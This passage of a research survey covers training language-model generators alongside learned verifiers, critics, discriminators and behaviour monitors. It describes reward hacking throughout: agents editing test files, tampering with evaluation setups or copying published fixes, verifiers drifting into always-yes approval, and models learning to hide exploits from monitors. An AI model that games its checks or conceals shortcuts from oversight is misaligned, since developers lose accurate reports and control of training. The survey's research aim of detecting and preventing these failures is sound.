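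| AceCoder-RM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC's lead over AceCoder-Rule is less than one point on both models, and Wu and colleagues do not report repeated coding runs. The evidence is clearer that RLAC matched AceCoder-Rule with much less data. RLAC also ran about 192,000 tests during training, 97.5% fewer than AceCoder-Rule's 7.86 million. Much of that reduction comes from using fewer problems. Per problem, RLAC ran about 96 tests, 73% fewer than AceCoder-Rule's average of about 357.

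Wu and colleagues froze the critic in one run to test whether it needed to keep learning. In another, they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. Both runs used a 4-billion-parameter generator and eight-sentence biographies.

| Run | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
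| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to a slightly higher FactScore. Wu and colleagues correctly object that the generator achieved this by stating fewer facts, but it also made fewer errors. Which biography is better depends on how a reader weighs four extra correct facts against one extra mistake.

Evidence from code more clearly favours updating the critic. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. However, the generator's final score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was only two problems higher with the updated critic (93.3%) than with the frozen one (92.1%).

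### A discriminator that learns alongside a correctness reward

An adversary can also judge qualities that a correctness test misses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a generator together with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the generator's outputs from demonstrations. The generator's reward is

(1 if the output passes the correctness test, otherwise 0) × D

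where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. A convincing imitation that fails the test therefore earns nothing.

In a bug-fixing task, training the generator on both the tests and the discriminator raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the generator often rewrote the whole program. Training on the discriminator alone kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

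Damani and colleagues also used arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated. An ideal discriminator would give an output with feature z the score

D(z) = ρ(z) / [ρ(z) + π(z)]

where ρ(z) is the feature's share among demonstrations and π(z) its share among the generator's outputs. If 90% of the generator's passing outputs cheated, each would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, while an honest one would score 0.9. Cheating becomes less profitable as it becomes more common, which a frozen verifier could not achieve.

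In the experiment, cheating increased around step 30, then fell to about 1% by the end, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Without the discriminator, more than 96% of outputs involved cheating, even with a KL penalty.

The formula also implies that an ideal discriminator would not keep cheating below the 10% rate found in the demonstrations. If the generator cheated in only 1% of its outputs, the discriminator would give those outputs a score of 0.91 and honest ones 0.48, which would encourage more cheating until the rate reached 10%. The real discriminator kept the rate lower, but developers should not count on that, because it is trained to score outputs by how closely they resemble the demonstrations, including their faults.

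### Cycling and imbalance

Players in an adversarial game can keep reacting to each other without either becoming more capable. Suppose a deceptive generator has two ways to disguise an error. The verifier accepts a disguise 10% of the time if its latest training data included it and 80% of the time otherwise. If developers retrain the verifier only on the latest outputs, the generator can switch disguises after each retraining and bring the acceptance rate back to 80%. If they kept examples of both disguises in the training data, the rate would stay at 10%.

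Kirchner and colleagues guard against forgetting by keeping data from every earlier round. They chose the proportions of old and new data partly by checking whether robustness increased over the rounds, so the steady improvement with their main verifier is somewhat less surprising than it seems. Damani and colleagues draw half of each discriminator batch from recent outputs and half at random from all earlier outputs that passed the correctness test. RLAC trains its critic only on proposals about current outputs, so the critic is more exposed to forgetting.

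Old data does not prevent every kind of cycling. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories alternately grew longer and shorter. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable. They acknowledge that their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

One player can also overpower the other. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the generator's compute produced similar training patterns. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute, training became unstable and the generator produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a deceptive generator so similar to it could easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and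 colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

A discriminator that is too strong causes a different problem. If D is close to zero for every output, correct and incorrect outputs earn almost the same reward and the generator learns very little. Damani and colleagues therefore stop updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80%. They also train it alone for the first 20 steps so that its early scores are not meaningless. In their image task, Anil and colleagues instead give the prover more updates when the verifier has been accurate for some time.

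RLAC needs both surviving and failed outputs for each prompt to form training pairs. Suppose each proposal exposes an error half the time, independently of the others. With one proposal per output, almost every group of ten outputs would contain both kinds. With four proposals, only 6% of outputs would survive, and about half the groups would have no survivor and so no training pair. Wu and colleagues used four proposals for biographies and two for code, partly to avoid losing too many pairs.

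### Attacks that training misses and errors that labels miss

Training against an adversary makes a verifier robust only to the weaknesses the adversary finds. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of their verifier-first game is complete and sound, but the proof lets the prover use any mapping from problems to solutions. A real generator explores only a small fraction of those mappings. When an attack fails within 8,000 steps, developers know that exploits have become harder to find, but a longer attack or a stronger generator might still succeed.

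Their procedure also differs from ordinary training because the generator returns to its original weights each round. This tests how well a verifier handles repeated attacks from the same starting point, but not whether it would stay accurate as one generator improved over a long run and moved on to harder problems.

The source of the labels also affects what the verifier can learn. Kirchner and colleagues label solutions by their final answers, so a solution that has invalid reasoning but the right answer counts as correct. The deceptive generator earns no positive reward for such a solution, and none is labelled wrong in the verifier's training data. The contractors, by contrast, judged whether the whole solution was valid.

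RLAC has a similar weakness in code because its training problems came without reference solutions. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write the solutions and kept those that passed the original tests. In one example, a program had to resize a drawing and fill the new area with empty pixels, but the generator's code erased the whole drawing. Before training, the critic proposed testing it on an empty canvas, which could not reveal the mistake. The trained critic proposed a filled canvas instead. But if the reference solution also erased the drawing, the two outputs would match and the validator would record a pass.

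Such shared mistakes are a particular concern when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct is both the generator and the source of the reference solutions. When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment with reference solutions from GPT-4o, the average score was 56.5 instead of 56.6. The gain therefore does not seem to depend on using the same model for both roles, though GPT-4o may share some of Qwen's misunderstandings.

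## One model as both generator and verifier

Some methods train a single language model to both solve problems and judge solutions, with the prompt determining which it does. This needs less memory than training two models, and what the model learns about solving problems can help it judge solutions. It also makes on-policy data easy to obtain, because the model learns to judge solutions it has just written.

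An experiment in *V₁* supports this last point. Researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write and verify code. One copy learned to verify using solutions it wrote at the current training step, while the other used solutions that the original model had written in advance. The first copy did better on every benchmark.

The disadvantage is that the generator and verifier start with the same blind spots, and an update to one also changes the other. They can come to agree more often without becoming more accurate, a problem called mutual overfitting here.

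### How agreement can replace correctness

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12. Five solutions give 15, two give 9 and one gives 12. There is no answer key, so the developer uses the most common answer, 15, as the label. Under GRPO, each of the five solutions that give 15 gets an advantage of +0.77, and each of the other three, including the correct one, gets −1.29. The model is also trained as a verifier on the same label, so it learns to accept solutions that give 15.

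After a few updates, all eight solutions may give 15. The average reward would then have risen from 0.63 to 1, while accuracy would have fallen from one in eight to zero. Every solution gets the same reward, so the advantages are zero and nothing in this group pushes the model away from the mistake.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, using majority-vote answers as labels. Nearly all the labels were wrong from the start. The share of solutions that gave the most common answer approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, which makes hard problems the riskiest.

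### CoVerRL and the consensus trap

Researchers at Zhejiang University and Baidu call this loop the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*, published in March 2026. They first studied it in TTRL, an earlier method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 70% of the majority labels were correct throughout training, but the share of correct individual rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%.

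Rewards can be more accurate than labels because a wrong label still penalises other wrong answers. If the label is 15, which is wrong, and two of eight solutions give 15 while the other six give different wrong answers, six of the eight rewards are right. If all eight solutions give 15, every reward is wrong. The same wrong label makes more rewards wrong as the model becomes more consistent.

CoVerRL tries to catch wrong majorities by having the model check its own solutions. Each training step works as follows.

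1. As generator, the model writes 32 solutions to a problem. The most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. As verifier, it checks up to eight solutions that reach this answer, looking for mistakes in each step. The problem stays in the training data only if the model accepts more than half of them.
3. The model then checks a solution with the least common answer the same number of times. Its reward as verifier is for accepting solutions with the majority answer and rejecting the one with the rare answer.
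4. Whenever it rejects a solution, it writes six revisions, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.
5. GRPO updates the model on all three tasks.

This procedure never directly teaches the verifier that a majority answer is wrong. If the verifier rejects the majority answer, the filter removes the problem. If it accepts the answer, training reinforces that verdict. In the example above, if the problem passed the filter, training would teach the verifier to accept 15 and reject 12, the correct answer. The method works only if the verifier learns to recognise bad reasoning on problems where the majority answer is right, then applies this skill to problems where the majority answer is wrong.

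The verifier did learn this to some extent. The share of wrong solutions it filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it continued to discard only about 5% of correct ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 majority answers are right. The early filter would leave 665 right labels and 234 wrong ones, so 74% would be right. The later filter would leave only 150 wrong ones, so 82% would be right. The actual share of right labels rose more, from 75% to 88%, so the majority answers themselves probably improved too.

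A simpler filter discards problems on which few solutions agree. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a related rule, rewarding an answer only when it has a clear lead. This avoids a weakness of GRPO, which gives the largest positive advantages to small majorities. But such filters cannot detect a wrong answer that most solutions agree on. In the CoVerRL experiments, a filter based on agreement helped at first, then lost its advantage as the model's answers became more alike.

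### What CoVerRL improved

The researchers trained three models on competition mathematics and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. When each model could check and revise its first answer, which TTRL does not train a model to do, average accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points higher than with TTRL. On first attempts, the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points.

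Each ablation removes one part of the method to indicate where the gains came from. The figures below are averages over the four tests for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training method | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| CoVerRL without training the verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| CoVerRL without revision training | 35.0% | 34.2% |
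| Full CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |

Nearly all the improvement disappeared when the model did not train as a verifier. But about two-thirds of the improvement after revision remained without the filter, the part designed to catch wrong majorities. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice at checking and revising, as it did in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments.

CoVerRL also reports that self-verification accuracy rose from about 55% to over 85%. This gain is for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, where accuracy rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. The other two models reached 81.2% and 77.2% on MATH500. On the science questions, the Llama model's accuracy fell slightly, from 56.9% to 55.2%.

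The headline figure also overstates how much the verifier's judgement improved. The Qwen2.5-7B model solved 50.1% of the MATH500 problems before training and 76.8% afterwards. If the verdicts concerned these first attempts, a verifier that accepted every answer would have become 26.7 points more accurate. The trained verifier was about 10 points more accurate than that rule, compared with 4 before training.

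Results on solutions from outside the training loop are better evidence of improvement. On the math part of RewardBench, a public test for models that judge responses, the Llama model's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's.

The training was also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers combined majority voting with an existing method for checking and revising, the verifier learned to reject everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They attribute CoVerRL's stability to using equal numbers of positive and negative examples and to replacing PPO with GRPO, but they made both changes at once.

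### What can break the circle without true labels

A majority vote adds no information about the correct answer to the problem being voted on, but a model can apply what it learns from one problem to another. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that this transfer explains why training on majority votes often works, even when many labels are wrong.

Each update combines gradients from many problems. In experiments, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, 76 problems had wrong majority answers, yet the update was still expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems, because the gradients from other problems outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

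A large batch helps useful gradients outweigh errors in unrelated directions, but not errors that share a direction. The sum of 100 gradient errors of equal size is typically about 10 times as large as one error if their directions are unrelated, and 100 times as large if their directions are the same. Useful gradients share a direction, so their sum also grows in proportion to the batch size.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random did not change the direction of the update, but the update lost its original direction when they flipped the same share by a common rule, targeting the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds a similar pattern in training with program-based verifiers, where shared parameters suppress exploits that work on few problems and amplify those that work on many.

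A learned verifier may remove some errors but make the remaining ones more alike. For example, a verifier biased towards confident explanations will favour them on every problem. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, majority votes produced updates closer to those from true answers than a learned reward model did. They did not test CoVerRL, where the verifier only filters the labels.

Their result also applies to single updates, not whole training runs. Training on true answers still gave better final results than majority voting, and the researchers expect majority voting to fail when a model revisits the same problems until its errors accumulate. This may have happened on AIME 2025.

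Another option is to have the verifier solve the problem before it judges a solution. Zhou (2026) first showed the danger of skipping this step in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

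Telling the judge to recompute the answer did not help, because seeing the proposed answer influenced its calculation. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, compared with only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Using these stricter verdicts as the training reward also prevented the rise in false positives.

Zhou explains this with a simple bound. If the judge solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer, then

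share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge could reason before answering but the generator could not, which gave the judge an unusually large advantage, and the bound was only 7%. On the problem whose correct answer is 12, a judge that answered 15 in five of eight attempts would accept 15 just as often. Solving first helps when the model is more accurate as a judge than as a generator, but not when it makes the same mistake in both roles.

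True labels are a more direct remedy, even if they cover only some problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), adding them substantially reduced collapse when an oracle chose which problems to label. A developer would have to choose the problems without knowing which majority answers were wrong.

### Soft-SVeRL and reward inflation

Even without majority voting, a model that judges itself can raise its reward by becoming more lenient. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, a May 2026 paper from the AI company Cohere, studied this in instruction following. Let π(y) be the probability of output y and r(y) the verifier's score for it. For a small update,

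change in average reward ≈ Σ r(y) × change in π(y) + Σ π(y) × change in r(y)

The first sum comes from producing outputs that already score well, and the second from giving the same outputs higher scores. The second sum is zero if the verifier is separate and frozen, but usually not if the generator and verifier share parameters, because any update to the generator then also changes the verifier. Standard policy-gradient algorithms compute only the first sum, but they don't stop the second from growing.

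For each prompt, a stronger model writes a checklist of requirements, such as "exactly three bullet points". The model being trained then writes a response and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the response meets each requirement. A response that passes every item earns a reward of 1, and one that passes only some earns partial credit.

When Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on its own verdicts without safeguards, its score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. They call the failure "always-yes collapse" because the verifier comes to approve almost every item, whether or not the response satisfies it.

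Their method adds three safeguards. The first is a fixed set of gold examples, each consisting of a response, a checklist item and a known verdict. The model continues to train on these as a verifier, so it loses reward on them if it changes what counts as a correct verdict. CoVerRL has no external anchor of this kind.

The second safeguard adds replayed outputs from the current generator, which cover mistakes that the fixed examples may not contain. The model judges each item several times. With eight votes, six or more "yes" votes make the item a positive example, three or fewer make it a negative one, and four or five exclude it. These labels still come from the model, so if it confidently approves a bad response, the error enters the training data, and only the gold examples can correct it from outside the model.

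The third is a penalty for saying "yes" too often. It applies when a response fails at least one item, and it covers every item in that response that received at least one "yes" vote. Some of these votes may be correct, since a response can fail one requirement and meet the others, so a penalty that is too strong would make the verifier too strict. The penalty disappears when the verifier approves every item of every response, so it can help prevent a collapse but could not reverse a complete one.

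The ablation runs lasted 100 steps.

| Training set-up | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Gold examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Same, with a weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Same, with replayed outputs | 76.27% |
| Same, with eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

Each change added less than a point, and Dash and colleagues reported the best learning rate for each setting, so the contribution of each part is uncertain. All four training runs also used gold examples, so it is unclear whether the other safeguards would be enough without them.

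Self-verification raised the score much less than a stronger external verifier did. Training for 500 steps with the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B as frozen verifiers raised the score to 84.2% and 85.0%, respectively. Runs of 200 steps reached 82.4% and 84.0%. When the initial Command R7B served as the frozen verifier for 200 steps, the score did not improve. The safeguards therefore made self-training useful but did not make up for a weak verifier.

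### ReVeal: using code execution as the check

When a model writes a program, running the code can supply evidence that the model cannot change. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) trains one model to write both a program and tests for it. A Python interpreter runs the tests, and the model uses the results to revise the program, for up to three rounds during training.

Running the code on tests does not by itself prevent the kind of shared mistake that could affect RLAC's reference solutions, because the model also writes each test's expected output. During training, Jin and colleagues therefore run each test on a known correct program first. If that program fails a test, they don't use the test to judge the model's own code.

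The reward has three parts. The first depends on how many of the dataset's tests the final program passes. The second rewards each revision for improving on the previous version. The third, given for each set of tests, is the share that the known correct program passes.

The last reward could encourage the model to write easy tests that are valid but find no bugs. To counter this, tests also receive credit when the next revision improves the program. The code receives no credit for the validity of later tests, so the model cannot benefit from writing a trivial program that is easy to test.

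The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88% during training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the trained ReVeal model solved 34.8% on its first attempt, 36.7% after three rounds and 38.7% after 25. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to give a single answer solved 32.8%. On another benchmark, CodeContests, ReVeal solved 33.6% and the single-answer model solved 21.0%.

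Rewarding the individual rounds also helped. With eight rounds on CodeContests, accuracy was 30.4% using all three rewards and 27.4% using only the reward for the final result. Using all three also stopped the model from breaking programs that were already correct, which happened in 2.4% of cases with only the final reward.

ReVeal needs labels during training, where the correct programs and the dataset's tests play the same role as rule-based labels do in PRIME and Cooper. The finished model writes and runs its own tests without a reference solution, but it cannot filter out invalid tests, which still made up about 12% of the total at the end of training. The method would also be hard to apply to the informal proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2, because no interpreter can run them.

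### How to detect mutual overfitting

The most reliable test is to get new labels for current outputs and keep those labels out of training. Zhou used an answer key this way to find the gap between the model's acceptance rate and its accuracy. The gap barely changed in a control run that trained on the key instead of the model's own verdicts, which suggests that self-judgement is the cause.

When each label requires an expert, a random sample of 200 outputs would measure accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a small drift. Labelling extra outputs that the verifier accepts would give a more precise estimate of its false positives.

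A second test uses a verifier with a different base model and different training data. This can expose habits that only the trained model accepts, but other models may accept the same errors. Zhou had several other models judge the Qwen model's wrong answers before and after self-training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdicts | 65% | 91% |
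| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Agreement from a separate model is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. Disagreement is more useful, since it identifies outputs that a human should label.

In the third test, a developer saves checkpoints of the model during training, has each one solve the same held-out problems, and then has each one judge the solutions from all of them. This is possible even when the generator and verifier share parameters, because one checkpoint can act as the generator and another as the verifier. Each set of solutions needs true labels only once, however many checkpoints judge it.

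The invented figures below show what two checkpoints might reveal. The last four columns give the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

| Pattern | True accuracy, early to late | Early solutions, early verifier | Late solutions, early verifier | Early solutions, late verifier | Late solutions, late verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy improvement | 40% to 60% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
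| Overfitting through leniency | 40% to 35% | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Overfitting through convincing errors | 40% to 40% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Overfitting through shared habits | 40% to 35% | 30% | 35% | 35% | 90% |

When training is going well, the early verifier is less accurate on later solutions, as expected from drift, but the later verifier is more accurate than the early one on both early and later solutions. A lenient verifier accepts wrong solutions from any checkpoint. Verifiers from every checkpoint accept convincing errors, but only the verifier trained with a given generator accepts errors that come from habits the two share.

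The overall acceptance rate would not distinguish these cases. If every verifier accepted 95% of correct solutions, the rate measured during training would rise in all four rows, from 56% to between 65% and 92%. A developer should also make a matching table for correct solutions to detect a verifier that has learned to reject unusual but valid ones.

Zhou ran part of this test by freezing the original judge and giving it later answers. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Since the judge had not changed, the answers must have become more convincing. *CoVerRL* measured its filter during training by pairing each generator with the verifier from the same step. Pairing generators and verifiers from different steps would help show whether the verifier improved in general or mainly adapted to the generator it trained with.

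*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies a fuller version to a different pair of roles, a searcher that finds evidence and a generator that uses it to answer questions. Researchers tested generators from several checkpoints with evidence from several searchers. A given generator seemed less accurate with evidence from later searchers, but those searchers had found correct evidence for a different set of questions. On questions for which every searcher had found correct evidence, the later searchers' evidence was no worse. A comparison of verifiers needs the same control, so that researchers don't mistake a change in the set of problems for a change in the models.

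## Qwen's behaviour monitor and Dynalize: adding checks during training

A developer who discovers an exploit can keep the main verifier instead of retraining it, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows the exploit. The developer can add further penalties as training reveals new exploits. A penalty affects only the outputs that trigger it, whereas retraining can change the verifier's judgement of any output. A penalty can also take effect quickly, because it needs only a description of the exploit that a program or language model can check. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a monitor of this kind for coding agents. Dynalize (October 2026) adds penalties to a preference reward model.

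### Why passing tests can reward shortcuts

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. The Qwen team built training tasks from real changes to public software projects. For each task, an automated pipeline restored the code to its state before the change and turned the project's tests into an outcome verifier. The pipeline kept a verifier only if the old code failed it and the repaired code passed.

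The tests check only the agent's final code. An agent can pass by working out the fix, finding someone else's published fix, or altering the tests, and it earns the same reward in each case.

The team had already closed some shortcuts by removing later versions of the code from each project's history and cutting off network access where a task did not need it. They then reviewed the trajectories of an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, which are full records of its commands, file edits and network requests. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of all trajectories, but in only 41.47% of those where it interfered with the evaluation set-up. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of trajectories, and passed in 72.34% of those.

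These associations don't establish causation, since an agent may try different shortcuts on easy and hard tasks. But they suggest that closing known loopholes had removed much of the benefit of tampering, while looking up solutions still helped.

### How new patterns enter the monitor

The monitor reads each trajectory and compares it with a list of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the risk it indicates and the response. When a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern, the training algorithm penalizes its tokens, whether or not the final code passed the tests. The reason given in *hacktrace* (2026) is that training should discourage failed attempts at shortcuts as well as successful ones.

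After each training interval, the team updates the list.

1. They sample trajectories from the current policy, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
2. A reviewing agent inspects these trajectories for shortcuts that have newly emerged.
3. Recurring patterns join the list, and the next round of training uses the updated monitor.

Sampling passes matters because a successful exploit that the monitor misses looks like any other pass. Requiring a pattern to recur makes the monitor less likely to penalise something harmless that happened once. The drawback is that a new exploit can earn full rewards until the next review.

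The Qwen team doesn't say when to remove patterns, so the list may keep growing. Another of their experiments suggests that adding rules doesn't always help. They wrote five versions of the instructions for a language model that evaluates whole code repositories. From the first version to the fourth, the share of tasks on which it picked the candidate with the best test results rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The fifth version added more prohibitions and procedures, and the share fell to 59.6%. The evaluator had to follow all those rules itself, so the result may not carry over to a monitor that matches patterns one by one.

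### What the monitor's results measure

The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested it on three variants of SWE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents repair real software. The figures below are averages over the three variants, and the last row is the sum of the first two.

| Share of trajectories | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
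| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The Qwen team counts only "clean" passes, meaning those that did not trigger the monitor. Without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training, even though the total pass rate could stay high. A developer who looked only at the test results would conclude that the monitor had made the agent worse.

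The same monitor defines both the penalty and the measure of success, so if training replaced the known exploits with ones that the monitor misses, the resulting passes would count as clean. The invented figures below, for 100 tasks, show two ways to get almost the same result.

| | Without monitor | With monitor, real improvement | With monitor, undetected exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine repairs | 40 | 60 | 40 |
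| Undetected exploits | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Detected exploits | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean passes reported | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Penalising detected behaviour may teach a model to conceal it instead of giving it up, as Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). A developer can't rule this out by testing the monitor in advance, because they also found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its success during training, just as accuracy on a fixed test set failed to predict how learned verifiers would hold up.

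The reviews after each interval concentrate on passing trajectories, which makes a large undetected exploit less likely. But the same reviews supply the monitor's patterns, so any exploit that the reviewing agent fails to recognise would be missing from the metric too. The Qwen team reports no independent review of the clean passes, such as experts reading a random sample, so the results do not distinguish exploits that training removed from exploits that went undetected.

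The measure can also exclude genuine repairs, because an agent may look through a project's history, trigger the monitor and still write the repair itself. Some of the 28.57% could therefore have been genuine repairs, in which case 40.22% understates the original agent's ability. Part of the rise in clean passes would then come from solving the same tasks without the suspicious behaviour.

Code can also pass the tests unflagged and still be wrong when the agent took no deliberate shortcut. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports on 873 trajectories from a dataset used to train a coding agent. In 19.4% of them, the agent's code passed the tests but behaved differently from the real repair on a case that the task description mentioned.

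One way to get better evidence is to test the agent where the shortcuts are unavailable. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a set-up that withholds the final tests while the agent works, then copies only its source code changes into a fresh environment and runs the tests there. Trajectory audits also check for answers obtained from outside. The Qwen team used a simpler version of this idea in a separate experiment on writing whole repositories, cutting off network access during testing. Running both SWE-Bench agents under such conditions would give a fairer comparison of their ability to repair code.

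### Whether the checks need to keep changing

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" and that verification must co-evolve with the generator. Their main comparison is between an updated monitor and no monitor, so it cannot establish this. A monitor that kept its initial patterns might have done nearly as well. The team reports no such run, and they list updating the evaluator along with the generator as a direction for future work.

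Their experiments on web pages offer some evidence that a better fixed verifier can be enough for a while. Policies trained against judges that inspected only code or screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated each page in a browser led to higher test scores, and code length stayed stable. The improvement came from giving the judge better evidence, and the team did not have to update the judge during the run.

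Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) came closer to the missing comparison in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 software tasks with deliberate weaknesses. They first fine-tuned it on 8,000 honest trajectories and 3,000 that exploited such weaknesses, so that exploits would appear early. A separate auditor with the true answers measured the results, and neither the penalties nor the repairs described below had access to it.

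Their own method leaves the reward for a suspicious output unchanged and repairs the task that allowed it. A language model proposes a change to the tests or their surroundings, and the change takes effect only if it passes three checks:

- the task itself stays the same;
- the suspicious output now fails;
- a reference solution, along with earlier outputs that raised no suspicion, still passes.

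The last two checks limit the harm from false alarms. If the suspicious output was a valid solution, a repair that made it fail would normally make the reference solution fail too, so the system would reject the repair.

| Method | Exploits among all training outputs | New tasks truly solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.90% | 21.67% |
| Penalty from a language model that reads the full output | 39.55% | 24.17% |
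| Penalty from fixed checks on how the code runs | 0.14% | 38.33% |
| No training on outputs those checks flag | 0.23% | 40.00% |
| Repairing tasks during training | 0.06% | 46.67% |

The third row counts against a strong version of the co-evolution claim. Four kinds of check, fixed before training, almost eliminated exploits for all 160 steps. This was a favourable case, because the checks covered the kinds of weakness the researchers had built into the tasks. The advantage of repair over a penalty is also hard to attribute to updating alone, since the two methods respond differently to the same evidence.

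Lu and colleagues also tested timing more directly by making the repairs before training began, and report that repairing during training worked better. On 32 further tasks, the tests were secure but covered too few cases. Isolating the tests in advance repaired none of these tasks, while repairs during training cut exploits to about a tenth. This is good evidence that some weaknesses become visible only once a policy starts to use them.

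Work on rubrics, the lists of criteria that a language model uses to score an output, suggests that how a rubric is updated matters as much as whether it is updated. A criterion that every output in a group satisfies has no effect on the advantages. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only these criteria. It trains a small Qwen3 model to write video scripts and averages the results over four runs.

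| Rubric | Fixed | Updated by RARE | Updated by an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rubric for each request | 71.98 | 75.80 | 70.37 |
| Shared rubric for each type of video | 72.81 | 73.89 | 71.61 |

The earlier methods did worse than keeping the rubric fixed. The method in the first row comes from *DR Tulu* (2025), which introduced evolving rubrics for research reports. Tian and colleagues had to adapt it to scripts, so the comparison may understate how well it can work. The same OpenAI model wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, but blind human comparisons also favoured RARE's scripts.

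Tian and colleagues also continued training from one saved checkpoint with either the old or the revised shared rubric, and the revised one gave better results for all three types of video. The same design would suit the Qwen monitor. Two runs would continue from the same checkpoint late in training, one with the original patterns and one with the updated ones, and an independent auditor would grade both.

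In another setting, *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes an agent whose developers use a rubric to diagnose its failures and improve the software around its language model. On held-out tasks, the system scored 53.7 with an evolving rubric, 45.8 without a rubric and 44.4 with the initial rubric left unchanged. The evolving rubric's lead is substantial, but the other two scores are too close to support much of a conclusion. The model's weights did not change, so the results are only weak evidence about reward hacking during training.

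### How Dynalize adds and removes penalties

Software at least has tests, but counselling and fiction have no program that can check their quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues apply added penalties to both. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a frozen preference reward model as the main judge of quality. The reward for a response y to an input x at step t is

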